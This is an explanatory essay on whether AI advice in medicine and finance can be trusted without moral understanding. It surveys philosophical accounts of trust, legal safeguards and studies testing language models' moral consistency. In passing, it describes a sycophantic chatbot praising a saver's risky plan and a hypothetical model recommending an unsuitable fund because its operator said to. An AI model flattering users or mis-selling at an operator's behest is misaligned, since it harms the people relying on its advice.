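# Does trustworthy AI advice in medicine and finance require moral understanding? The argument and the safeguards used instead

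## What it means to trust advice, and what the safeguards are

AI advice in medicine and finance is guidance about a person's symptoms, treatment, savings or debts that comes from software rather than a doctor or financial adviser. Much of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce answers by predicting what comes next. Some philosophers and economists hold that nobody should trust such advice, because the system has no goodwill towards the person asking, no grasp of what matters morally, and nothing to lose when it is wrong. In practice, medicine and finance rely instead on outside testing, review by a qualified person, licensing, and laws that hold someone liable for harm.

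Many people already ask AI for health advice. The Pew Research Center, an independent pollster, surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as attempting a diagnosis or understanding lab results (Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, claims in *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) that, by its own count, more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT healthcare questions every day.

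The polling firm Gallup studied financial guidance with Edward Jones, which sells the services of human advisers and so has a stake in the comparison. Three-quarters of Americans sought financial guidance in the past year, according to Kemp in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* reports that 18% of those seekers used AI tools, which is about one in seven of all adults. The Korea Times' *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026) reports that only 3% of adults told Gallup they trust AI "a great deal" on money. Most people who used AI for financial guidance therefore relied on it without trusting it a great deal.

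### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on a person or thing means acting on the expectation that it will perform as predicted. This does not require certainty. Someone who sets an alarm clock and goes to sleep is relying on the clock, even if it has failed once before.

Trusting someone involves more than relying on them. According to the entry *Trust* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished the two by how we can be let down: people we merely rely on can disappoint us, but people we trust can betray us. We are disappointed when an alarm clock breaks, whereas a doctor who recommends an operation because she needs the fee betrays her patient. Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance, and the main candidates are goodwill, a shared interest and an obligation. In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues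 that AI systems lack all of these, so patients can rely on them but cannot trust them.

Trust is also an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person being trusted. Patients can trust quacks and distrust good doctors. Polls measure only the attitude, so people's trust in AI tools, or their use of them, is not evidence that the tools are trustworthy. LBC's *Brits using AI to help them invest 'may not be protected'* reports a survey by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, of people aged 18 to 40 who own investments or are thinking of buying some. In it, 56% said that they trust AI tools, and four in five of the less experienced investors had used them for investment decisions.

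To deserve trust, an adviser must be competent and willing to do what the client is counting on. Both are relative to a task, so a woman may sensibly trust her doctor to choose a drug but not a pension fund. Accounts of trust disagree about whether the adviser must also be willing for the right reasons. If "trustworthy advice" means advice from a source with the right motives, then an LLM without motives cannot give it, however accurate its answers, and no experiment could show otherwise. If it means advice that a person can safely act on, then whether it requires moral understanding is an empirical question, which depends on how often the advice is wrong, who catches the errors, and whether a system with moral understanding would make fewer of them.

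### Moral understanding and its neighbours

The standard account of moral understanding comes from a 2009 paper by the philosopher Alison Hills. In her view, understanding why an act is right or wrong means having a set of abilities concerning the reason for it. For example, a doctor should tell a patient about the risks of a drug because the patient is the one who must live with the result. Someone who understands this can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also draw the conclusion from the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones.

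The difference between knowing a rule and grasping the reason for it shows in new cases. A student who learned from a lecturer that doctors should disclose risks may even know why. Suppose a patient says she would rather not hear the numbers. A student who has only the rule recites them anyway, while one who grasps the reason sees that the decision is the patient's, that this may include deciding not to hear them, and that it would be wise to ask whether she wants someone else to hear them for her.

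In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa replied to Hills that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and not something more than knowledge. She argued that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. The disagreement makes little practical difference for advice, because on either account the adviser needs to judge unfamiliar cases correctly, based on the considerations that matter.

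People often confuse moral understanding with moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason. An LLM may give a perfect reply to the patient who does not want the numbers because its training text contained many similar conversations. It is harder to test whether the LLM also responds to the considerations that make the reply appropriate, which researchers call moral competence. Hills's abilities are difficult to test for because people demonstrate all of them in words, and an LLM could produce the right words without having the abilities.

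Moral agency differs from moral understanding because it means being answerable for one's acts. According to Hatherley, an agent is responsible only if it is blameworthy when it fails. A careless doctor is to blame for a bad prescription even if she never grasped why carelessness is wrong. A retired colleague who reads the file may understand perfectly why it was wrong but is not to blame. Goodwill means caring about the person one advises. It guarantees very little about judgement, since an affectionate uncle can give ruinous investment tips. Understanding doesn't guarantee goodwill either, since a fraudster may be able to explain exactly why it is wrong to empty a widow's account and still do it.

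The usual complaint about AI advice combines three objections. The first, that the system does not care, concerns goodwill. The second, that it has nothing to lose, concerns agency and the law. Only the third, that it does not grasp what matters, concerns moral understanding. Someone could fix one of these defects without fixing the others.

### Two invented examples

How much moral understanding does a piece of advice call for? The two cases below are invented, and so are all their numbers.

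A frail 84-year-old woman has fallen twice this year. She has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. A blood thinner makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely. Suppose that among 100 patients like her without the drug, 6 have a stroke and 3 a serious bleed within a year. Among 100 who take it, 3 have a stroke and 9 a serious bleed. So for every 100 patients, the drug prevents 3 strokes and causes 6 serious bleeds.

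Those are factual claims, which an adviser can get wrong and somebody else can check against trials and patient records. But no trial can settle whether avoiding 3 strokes is worth 6 bleeds, because that depends on how bad each would be for her. If she counts a stroke as *w* times as bad as a bleed, the drug is worth taking when 3*w* > 6, or *w* > 2. Given the same facts, a woman who nursed her sister through years without speech might put *w* at 5 and be right to take the drug. Another woman, for whom a long hospital stay would mean never going home, might put it at 1 and be right to decline.

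The decision depends on the patient's value for *w*. An adviser who says "take it" without asking the patient has still used some value, perhaps his own or that of the committee that wrote the guideline. An LLM's recommendation also depends on a value, which comes from its training, and possibly neither the patient nor the developer knows what it is.

The adviser's own morals therefore matter less than one might expect. He should ask the patient what she fears, report the bleeding figures honestly even if he would prefer her to take the drug, and leave the decision with her. Most of this can be written as a rule, and an outsider can check whether a doctor or a chatbot follows it. But suppose she says she will refuse the drug because she has been a burden to her daughter for long enough. This may be her own weighing of the risks, or it may come from loneliness or family pressure. Whoever wrote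 the rule may not have foreseen such a case, and an adviser needs something like Hills's abilities to see that a question is still open.

Suppose a saver has £10,000 to spare and a mortgage at 5% interest. Paying down the mortgage would save him £500 over the next year for certain. Suppose that if he put the money into a share fund instead, he would be equally likely to gain £2,400 or lose £1,000 over that year. Investing would then gain him £700 on average, which is more than £500. Compared with repaying, he would be £1,900 better off in a good year but £1,500 worse off in a bad one.

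The factual part is larger here than in the patient's case. It includes the fund's likely returns, the tax, any charge for early repayment, and whether he has cash set aside for emergencies. The value judgment is how much a shortfall would matter to him. If each pound of shortfall counts *k* times as much as a pound of extra gain, investing is better only when 1,900 is greater than 1,500*k*, which means *k* is below about 1.27. A saver who puts *k* at 2 because he would lie awake over the loss should repay.

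Again, the value belongs to the client. The adviser can add his own interest, but should not. If he earns a percentage of the money he manages, he gains when the client invests and gets nothing when the client repays the bank. Keeping his fee out of the calculation takes loyalty or an enforced rule, not great moral insight.

### Why people defer to advisers they cannot check

Few patients or savers could verify the bleeding figures or the fund's figures themselves. They can still defer to professionals, often ones they have just met, because institutions have done part of the checking for them. A licence means that the holder has passed examinations and that a regulator can take away the right to practise. The professional standard of care is the skill and care that a competent member of the profession would use in the same circumstances. A doctor who falls below it and injures a patient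 may have to pay compensation, even if she was kind. Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. Hatherley traces a doctor's fiduciary duty to the patient's vulnerability and the power this gives the doctor.

Finance has similar arrangements, with more gaps. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) says regulators built the system around a licensed adviser who owes the client a duty of care and carries insurance against claims by clients. In the United States, an adviser who breaches a fiduciary duty faces sanctions, lawsuits and possibly criminal charges, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*, but not every adviser owes that duty, depending on whether they are a registered investment adviser, a stockbroker or an insurance agent. In Britain, customers of an FCA-authorised firm can take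 a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service and are more likely to be covered by a compensation scheme, according to ABC Money's *FCA warns a third of UK adults have seen AI investment promotions* (2026).

None of this requires anybody to establish that the adviser means well, but moral understanding still matters. The law uses open-ended terms such as "loyalty" and "reasonable care" because no legislator could list every case in advance. It therefore relies on advisers to work out what their duty requires in everyday situations, without a lawyer's help. A safeguard for AI has to work without assuming that the adviser can do this, or return the judgment to a person who can.

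### Three safeguards for AI advice

In outside verification, somebody checks the system's answers against an independent standard, regardless of how the system reached them. For instance, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient scenarios, had three doctors judge how urgently each patient needed care, and compared those judgements with the advice of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product (Digital Health, *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, 2026). For the woman with the irregular heartbeat, this kind of check would catch a false bleeding rate. It could not determine what *w* should be for her, but it could show whether the system's answers leave room for her to choose.

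In human review, a qualified person checks an AI answer before it takes effect, or checks a sample of answers afterwards. Checking beforehand can protect the individual patient, while sampling finds a pattern of errors only after it has affected some patients. Both depend on the reviewer's attention, and people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Review does bring back a person who can notice the remark about being a burden, provided that the remark reaches them.

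Strictly speaking, all such checking leaves less room for trust. Trusting people means leaving them some discretion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that past a certain point, the more we monitor and constrain people, the less we trust them. A patient who accepts a chatbot's figures because a hospital has tested them is relying on the chatbot without trusting it, and if she trusts anyone, it is the people who ran the test.

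Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm one has caused or is responsible for, acts on the firm's incentives rather than directly on the answer or the decision. Suppose one answer in 100,000 leads to an injury that costs £200,000. A firm that must pay for such injuries pays an average of £2 per answer, so it has a reason to spend up to that amount per answer on preventing them. Without liability, its only reasons to prevent them would be its reputation and its conscience. Liability can work even if the system fears and understands nothing, because the pressure falls on the people who build and sell it. But they face that pressure only where the law gives them a duty to the user and an injured user can prove that the advice caused the harm.

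## Hatherley's argument that medical AI can be relied on but not trusted

Testing, review and liability can make AI advice safer without giving the system any concern for the person it advises. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley would call such a system reliable but not trustworthy. His 2020 paper predates ChatGPT, and its examples are systems that detect eye disease in images or predict which patients will return to hospital, but his reasons apply to any AI system. Several philosophers have since replied to them.

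### The argument

Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave home at 9am and return at 7pm every Monday for a month. He plans to break in next Monday while she is out. Brendan has a chronic illness, and Dr Smith has looked after him for 15 years. When his pain gets worse he makes an appointment, confident that she will find some way to relieve it. Both men are relying on somebody, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. Hatherley asks what Brendan's attitude has that Stan's lacks, and his answer gives him an argument about AI:

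1. Trusting someone to do something is more than relying on them to do it.
2. What trust adds is either the right motives in the trusted person or an obligation on that person to do what we trust them to do.
3. An AI system has no motives.
4. An AI system cannot bear such an obligation, because it makes no sense to blame it when it fails.
5. Therefore people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it.

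The second premise combines several accounts of trust. Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill towards us, as distinct from their habits or their fear. Jane's Mondays are a habit. A doctor who prescribes carefully only because she dreads a lawsuit is, on Baier's account, someone her patients can rely on but do not trust. (When the economist Andrew Lo objects that an AI adviser has no penalties to fear, he is therefore describing a missing cause of reliability, and not anything Baier would have called trust.)

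Karen Jones added a condition on this goodwill, which is that the trusted person must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Dr Smith meets this condition if she stays late to call the pain clinic because Brendan is counting on her, but a doctor who makes the same call because she hates leaving a file open does not, even though her patient gets the same treatment.

Russell Hardin's account of trust requires less warmth. He said that I trust you when I believe that your interests include mine, so that you take my interests into account "because they are mine". He also said he would not trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to discover his interests and try to serve them, although he might come to rely on it heavily. AI developers hope to build roughly this kind of assistant, so on Hardin's view people could not trust it, however much its service improved.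 Hatherley quotes Hardin's remark about the automaton but adds no argument for it.

Philip Nickel and Krist Vaesen distinguish two kinds of expectation. I rely on you when I predict that you will do something, and I trust you when I judge that you ought to do it. Hatherley takes this to mean that trust creates an obligation, with some exceptions. For example, a friend who is a dermatologist would have no duty to try to take out your wisdom teeth, even if you trusted her to do it.

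From these accounts Hatherley concludes that in its relation to a patient, an AI system has no motivation, whether goodwill or a shared interest, and no responsibility. If it misses a diagnosis and the patient dies an avoidable death, people will hold the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible, not the software. Trusting it would be like trusting the sun to rise. He therefore thinks the European Union's expert group on AI should have called for "reliable AI" rather than "trustworthy AI". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on that group, had made a similar complaint.

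If AI remains a tool like a stethoscope, little changes for patients, because they still trust the doctor who interprets it. But if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatment, doctors would have to defer to it, and patients would depend on something they cannot trust. In 2020 this was mostly a prediction. Hatherley cites a review that found AI equal to doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but only 14 of the 31,587 articles in the review's search had compared the two on the same test data. People who consult a chatbot at home already get AI advice without a doctor to interpret it.

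Hatherley's doctoral thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2023), extended the worry to care, empathy and communication. It argued against the cardiologist Eric Topol, who expects AI to free doctors from paperwork and give them time for their patients. Who is right depends largely on how hospitals use the time they save, and analysing the word "trust" can't settle that.

Two of the premises are weaker than they look. The third was easy to accept for software that reads retinal images, but LLMs can convincingly imitate caring whether the user gets well, so anyone who denies that they have motives now has to argue for that. The two scenes give the second premise little support because Stan and Brendan differ in too many ways. Jane doesn't know that anyone is counting on her, owes Stan nothing, and would call the police if she found out, whereas Brendan has had 15 years to get to know Dr Smith. A better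 test is a man in an emergency department who lets a doctor he has never met stitch his hand. He knows almost nothing about her motives, yet most people would say that he trusts her.

### From motives to moral understanding

None of the five steps mentions moral understanding, so the argument needs a further premise to show that AI advice is untrustworthy because the system lacks that understanding.

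The most promising argument that trust requires moral understanding is based on blame. We don't blame a toddler who gives his grandmother's heart pills to the dog, because he cannot understand why it is wrong. Perhaps only those who can grasp moral reasons are open to blame, and only those open to blame can have obligations. In that case, a system without moral understanding cannot take on the obligation that trust involves. This seems plausible, but it shows only that moral understanding is necessary for trust in Hatherley's sense, not for advice that a person can safely act on.

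Moral understanding is not sufficient for trustworthy advice. A fraudster may be able to explain why it is wrong to empty a widow's account and still empty it. His understanding may even make him more dangerous, because he knows which warnings a decent adviser would give, and can give the minor ones so that nobody notices he has left out the major one. So even if an LLM passed every test of moral understanding, a patient would still need to know what it used that understanding for.

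A volunteer on a debt helpline might work from a script. She must ask about rent and heating before credit cards, never recommend a loan from a company that funds the helpline, and pass the call to a supervisor if somebody else seems to be answering for the caller. Even if she has never wondered why that last rule exists, her callers still get honest advice, and a woman whose husband is whispering the answers reaches a supervisor.

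Whoever wrote that rule needed moral understanding, and the supervisor needs it to handle the call, but the volunteer only has to recognise when the rule applies. A helpline therefore needs some moral understanding, though the person who gives the advice often doesn't. The difficult calls are those that no rule covers, as with the patient who felt she was a burden. A volunteer with ordinary decency may sense that something is wrong and ask for help anyway. Experiments are needed to find out whether an AI system would do the same and how often such calls come in.

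### Is reliability enough?

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, makes what he calls a "so what" objection. He argues that if trust requires motives, nobody can trust an algorithm, but that this is trivial because patients mostly care whether its outputs are accurate and consistent. He compares Hatherley's complaint to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Mainz thinks that if an algorithm consistently does better than doctors, all things considered, doctors ought to follow it.

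This is persuasive where somebody has measured the algorithm's performance on the task. But goodwill also gives a patient reason to expect decent treatment in situations nobody has measured. If Brendan develops a symptom that Dr Smith has never seen, he can expect her to look it up or send him to a specialist, because she wants him to get better. Anyone who doesn't appeal to goodwill needs another reason to expect decent treatment in such situations.

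Mainz also denies that trust creates obligations. In his example, a doctor, Jones, tells his patient, Smith, that he will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Both men are Jehovah's Witnesses, and Smith refuses. Smith trusts Jones not to tell Smith's wife Clara, an atheist, that the transfusion was an option. Jones keeps quiet, and Smith dies. Mainz finds it implausible that Jones had a moral obligation to keep this from Clara. People who regard medical confidentiality as a moral duty, and not just a legal one, will disagree. Even if Mainz is right, this doesn't show that AI can be trusted. If a doctor's obligations come from her job rather than from her patients' trust, software that nobody can blame still cannot take them on.

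Another opponent whom Hatherley quotes, the philosopher Alex John London, argued in 2019 that anyone who wants to secure trust in a system must make its accuracy relative to the alternatives a central concern. In reply to people who want AI to be explainable, he pointed out that medicine has never met that standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London's argument also works against requiring AI to have goodwill, because doctors already rely on drugs, which have no goodwill either.

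An LLM may answer the same question differently when the patient rephrases it or the company updates the model, whereas two aspirin tablets from the same packet are alike. A trial of one version with one set of questions therefore covers less than a drug trial does. London himself wanted regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which it had been shown to be accurate, and a chatbot that discusses any illness with anyone does not fit that rule.

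Other critics defend explanations. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, reply that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that accuracy helps nobody if doctors don't use the system. According to the Hastings Center Report article *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even an approximate account of how a system works can make a doctor and an AI more accurate together. If so, explanations can help catch errors, whether or not they are needed for trust.

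Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, work out the case for reliability in more detail. A black box algorithm is one whose steps no human can follow. A common remedy is a second program that explains the first. For instance, if the first program diagnoses skin cancer from a photograph of a mole, the second might produce a heatmap of the areas that led to the diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma object that the doctor now has to believe that the heatmap describes the first program correctly, and she can't check that either.

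They propose that doctors judge an algorithm by its results, a view they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing an output if the algorithm that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is "dose-AI", an imagined program that calculates chemotherapy doses. To test its reliability, they would compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether they depend on quirks of the model, review the program's record in use, and ask experts to judge it.

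One user's good experience is much weaker evidence. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, and its errors fall at random. About 11% of users who ask it ten questions (0.8¹⁰) would see no mistakes. They might well conclude that it hardly ever makes any, although its next answer would still have a 20% chance of being wrong.

The problem with reliabilism is that a process is reliable only at a particular task in a particular setting. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge this, noting that Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Dose-AI at least has a single task. When a chatbot answers a question about chest pain and then one about a pension, its record on questions like the first is poor evidence of its reliability on the second.

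Durán and Jongsma also limit their own conclusion, saying that a justified belief in the output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Doctors who accept this result could still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. As with the blood thinner, somebody has to weigh one harm against another, and Durán and Jongsma leave this to the doctor and the patient. A patient using a chatbot at home has to do this alone or let the chatbot do it for her.

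### Kinds of trust that might fit AI

According to Simion and Kelp's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), Mark Ryan agreed with Hatherley in a 2020 paper that no proper account of trust applies to AI, and that we should therefore speak only of reliance. Others have looked for an account that does apply.

Mainz cites a definition by Mark Coeckelbergh, on which calling an artificial agent trustworthy means that people believe it will do what it is supposed to do. This definition has the awkward result that an incompetent chatbot would be trustworthy if enough people believed it would do what it is supposed to do.

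Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) replied to Hatherley in *Trust does not need to be human*, arguing that to trust a medical AI is to rely on it with little monitoring or control. Similarly, *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports that experts agreed to define trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health task. Both definitions describe behaviour that a hospital could measure by counting how often its doctors check the system's output. But they apply both to a doctor who never checks out of carelessness and to one who has good reason not to check. The experts therefore added that people should promote only warranted trust. Deciding whether trust is warranted raises the questions about evidence again, and goodwill plays no part in answering them.

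In *Intentional machines*, Starke, van den Brule and colleagues (2021) defend trust in medical AI against the charges that it is conceptually confused and that it is dangerous. They argue that an AI system carries the intentions of the people who made it. This is true to an extent, since a team that builds a sepsis alarm intends to save babies, and that intention shapes what the alarm does. But if the intentions belong to the team, any trust they deserve also belongs to the team rather than to the alarm. A company may also have several intentions, such as giving good health advice and keeping its users subscribed, and a patient can't tell which shaped the answer she got.

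The 2026 review *Beyond the algorithm* reports a more modest proposal from Ramón Alvarado. He would allow AI at most "epistemic trust", the kind we give to something purely as a source of information, and he leaves open whether AI deserves even that. Epistemic trust would suit a chatbot that states a drug's bleeding risk, but it fits less well once the chatbot recommends taking the drug.

Simion and Kelp think that accounts of trustworthiness based on goodwill are too centred on humans. They quote Simon Blackburn's observation that we often trust people without knowing much about their psychology, as the man in the emergency department does. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A person or system is maximally trustworthy at a task if this disposition is as strong as possible, and less trustworthy the further it falls short. Calling it simply "trustworthy"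 means that it comes close enough to the maximum for the purpose at hand. Presumably a system that reads mammograms must come closer than one that books appointments.

Simion and Kelp argue that software gets obligations from its function. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there is a way it ought to beat, and a heart that beats otherwise is malfunctioning even though nobody blames it. An artefact can have a design function, which comes from what its designer intended, and an etiological function, which comes from its history. Knives, for example, still exist partly because they cut and people benefited from that. Where the two functions conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one. On their view, a cancer-detection system designed so that it cannot recognise the simplest tumours is untrustworthy even though it works as designed, because such systems exist to find tumours.

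This account doesn't require AI to have a psychology, and it explains why testing bears on trustworthiness. Dong-yong Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, objected that having a function does not oblige anything to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024), replying in *Trustworthy AI*, concede part of this. They say a satnav that nobody installs has violated no obligation, because the norm applies only when a device is operating normally in normal conditions. That clarifies when the norm applies, but a critic can still say that "the satnav ought to find the route" only means that we expect it to, or that it would be defective if it didn't. Hatherley's argument was about obligations that someone can be blameworthy for breaching, and a defective satnav is not blameworthy.

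J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raised a more damaging case, YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It might do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and on Simion and Kelp's account it would then be perfectly trustworthy. Simion and Kelp accept this, but only in the sense that the system is trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gang member who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. They add that moral norms govern how we should use the recommender but don't affect how trustworthy it is.

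This concession creates a problem for advice. People may keep using a chatbot partly because it tends to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. If that helps to explain why the chatbot is still on the market, then agreeing with people is one of its etiological functions. A chatbot that tells a saver his plan to put everything into one share is brilliant would then be functioning properly. Simion and Kelp can answer that it is trustworthy as a companion but not as an adviser. But then somebody has to decide that the chatbot counts as an adviser and hold it to an adviser's standards, because its function alone doesn't determine that.

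Their practical argument for keeping the word "trust" is that AI already detects some cancers much better than doctors do, and patients who don't trust it may be unwilling to rely on it, so telling them that reliance is enough won't help. That is a good reason to show patients the AI's test results, but a poor one for choosing one definition of trust over another.

### Trust in institutions

Hatherley writes only about trust between persons, and in a footnote he sets aside trust in groups and institutions, such as a particular hospital or medicine as a whole. But much of the trust in an emergency department depends on the institution. A man who comes in with a cut hand at 3am trusts a doctor he has never met because she works at the hospital, and he trusts the hospital to employ only qualified doctors. Hatherley's argument leaves open whether trust in AI advice could work the same way.

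Fei Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, accepts that today's AI lacks goodwill and can be reliable but not trustworthy. But an AI system belongs to a network that also includes people, and she argues that we can and should trust the network if its technology is reliable and its people are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat a group of people unjustly even when everyone in it means well and every machine works, as in systemic racism. Their reply leaves open that an institution might earn trust in another way, for example by checking how each group of its patients fares and correcting any problems it finds.

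Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, reverse the usual order. They want reliance to come first, backed by law and regulation, and think that trust may follow once those arrangements have been shown to work. Patients then don't have to make themselves vulnerable before anyone has earned their trust. Michiel De Proost, a bioethicist at Ghent University, notes that a healthy kind of distrust has already helped medicine overcome the assumption that the doctor always knows best. The need for trust does move to the regulator, since patients can't inspect regulation any more than they can inspect an algorithm. But regulators are people, who can have motives and take the blame, and they can publish their decisions for courts and journalists to examine.

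In *Not someone, but something*, an opinion paper without new evidence, Beger (2025) agrees that patients should trust the accountable system around an AI rather than the AI itself. But he warns that responsibility can spread across developers, regulators, hospitals and users until nobody is clearly in charge. Hatherley's example of the avoidable death shows this danger. He lists the designers, the supervising doctor and the hospital as possibly responsible, and each can blame the other two.

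So it matters whether anyone has taken on the obligation that the software can't. A hospital that tests a system on its own patients, tells its doctors when to overrule it, and accepts responsibility for its mistakes gives patients someone to trust, even though no one there may know how the system reached its answer. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot could do something similar, but if it tells users not to treat the answers as medical or financial advice, it declines the obligation. Users can then rely on the chatbot as far as the evidence supports, but no one has promised them that its advice is fit to act on.

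## Tests of whether language models have moral competence

If software has no goodwill, people need some other reason to expect it to behave well in cases nobody foresaw. In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed one in *Nature*. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, calls for tests that distinguish moral competence, which means responding to the considerations that make an answer appropriate, from mere moral performance. Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models, so some of these researchers work for a company whose products would be tested.

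According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the roadmap starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, how she uses it. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes although she knows the grammar, so her performance is worse than her competence. The worry about LLMs is the opposite, that they perform well with little or no competence.

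### Why competence might be better evidence than performance

Suppose two chatbots each correctly answer all 200 questions on a test about medical confidentiality. One has learned to recommend keeping the secret, which happened to be the right answer every time. The other weighs a patient's interest in controlling who knows about her illness against the danger that silence may pose to other people. Then a woman writes that her brother, a school bus driver, has told her in confidence that he has been having blackouts. Only the second chatbot is likely to treat this case differently, but a hospital that had seen only the scores couldn't have told the two apart.

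The main reason for testing competence is that nobody can try a chatbot on every case it will meet. If it responds to the right considerations in the cases people do try, it will probably respond to them in others. Joshua May, who teaches philosophy at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, and his co-authors write that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale" (quoted by the university's news service, UAB Reporter, 2026). They want this evidence before anybody relies on AI to decide, for example, who gets an organ transplant. They also think it would help to establish public trust, because people could see how and why a model responds as it does.

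The argument about public trust depends on whether the reasons an LLM gives are the ones that produced its answer. An LLM can give a good reason for an answer it reached in some other way, so its explanation may be no more reliable than a heatmap used to explain a cancer diagnosis. A better test is to change the facts of a case and see whether the answer changes when it should.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar say in *Beyond Verdicts* that how well an LLM understands moral concepts does not predict how well it conforms to them. For instance, a model might explain clearly why it is wrong to sell a pensioner an unsuitable fund, and then recommend the fund because the company running the chatbot has told it to promote that product. This model lacks competence by the roadmap's definition, because its output isn't morally appropriate. Someone who tested it only by asking it to discuss cases would not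 discover this.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also considers a stronger definition, on which moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current LLMs do not have it. That definition in effect restores Hatherley's goodwill condition, and it's hard to see how any set of questions could show that a model meets it. May uses the weaker definition. He does not believe current systems meet even that, but he thinks future ones might.

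### Telling competence from imitation

The text LLMs learn from includes many of the moral tests psychologists wrote for people, along with discussions of the answers. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, for example, describes giving ChatGPT the Moral Competence Test, an existing questionnaire about a doctor's dilemma and a workplace dispute. A model could do well on such a test by reproducing what people usually write about it. The roadmap calls this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

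Haas and colleagues therefore want questions that are not in any model's training data, designed so that guessing what the questioner wants to hear won't work. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a man both a father and a half-brother. Few people have written about such a family, so a model has little to copy. A model that goes by resemblance might condemn the arrangement as incest, while one that responds to the reasons behind the taboo should base its answer on whether anybody had sex with a relative and whether anybody was harmed or pressured. Testers will need a steady supply of such questions, because each one loses its value once it has been published and a new model has been trained on it.

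They also want testers to ask the same question in different words and formats. UAB Reporter says the paper cites research in which models gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) measured how much such details can matter. It used the Moral Machine scenarios, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and somebody has to choose which of two groups it will kill. Oh and Demberg gave thousands of these choices to four models that Meta and Mistral released in 2023 and 2024, then repeated them with trivial changes, such as calling the options (A) and (B) instead of Case 1 and Case 2. A model whose answer depends only on who would die should choose the same outcome every time.

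None of the four models came close to answering consistently. The new labels alone changed 20% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, and 53% of those from Llama 2 7B. Llama 3.1 70B chose the same outcome in all 16 versions of a question only 12.6% of the time, and Llama 2 7B never did. When the two outcomes changed places, Mistral 7B changed its choice 78% of the time, because it tended to pick the same label whatever it stood for.

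Some of this inconsistency is harmless. When two groups differed only in sex, Llama 3.1 70B's choices disagreed between versions in 70% of cases on average. But there is no good reason to prefer saving either sex, so a consistent answer would have been no better. When the groups differed only in size, the average fell to 22%, which suggests that the number of deaths did affect the model's choice. Yet swapping the labels, so that the first outcome was called 2 and the second 1, produced disagreement in 73% of those cases. This inconsistency is much harder to excuse, because the number of deaths matters on almost any moral view.

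Oh and Demberg also found that researchers can easily mistake a bias in how a model answers for a value. In the data from an earlier study, choosing Case 1 meant saving pets rather than humans about three times as often as the reverse, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to value pets more than people. In simpler scenarios, where the choice was between killing people and sparing them, the models were highly accurate however the question was worded. The problems therefore arose when considerations conflicted, which is also when patients and savers most need advice.

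### Weighing many considerations at once

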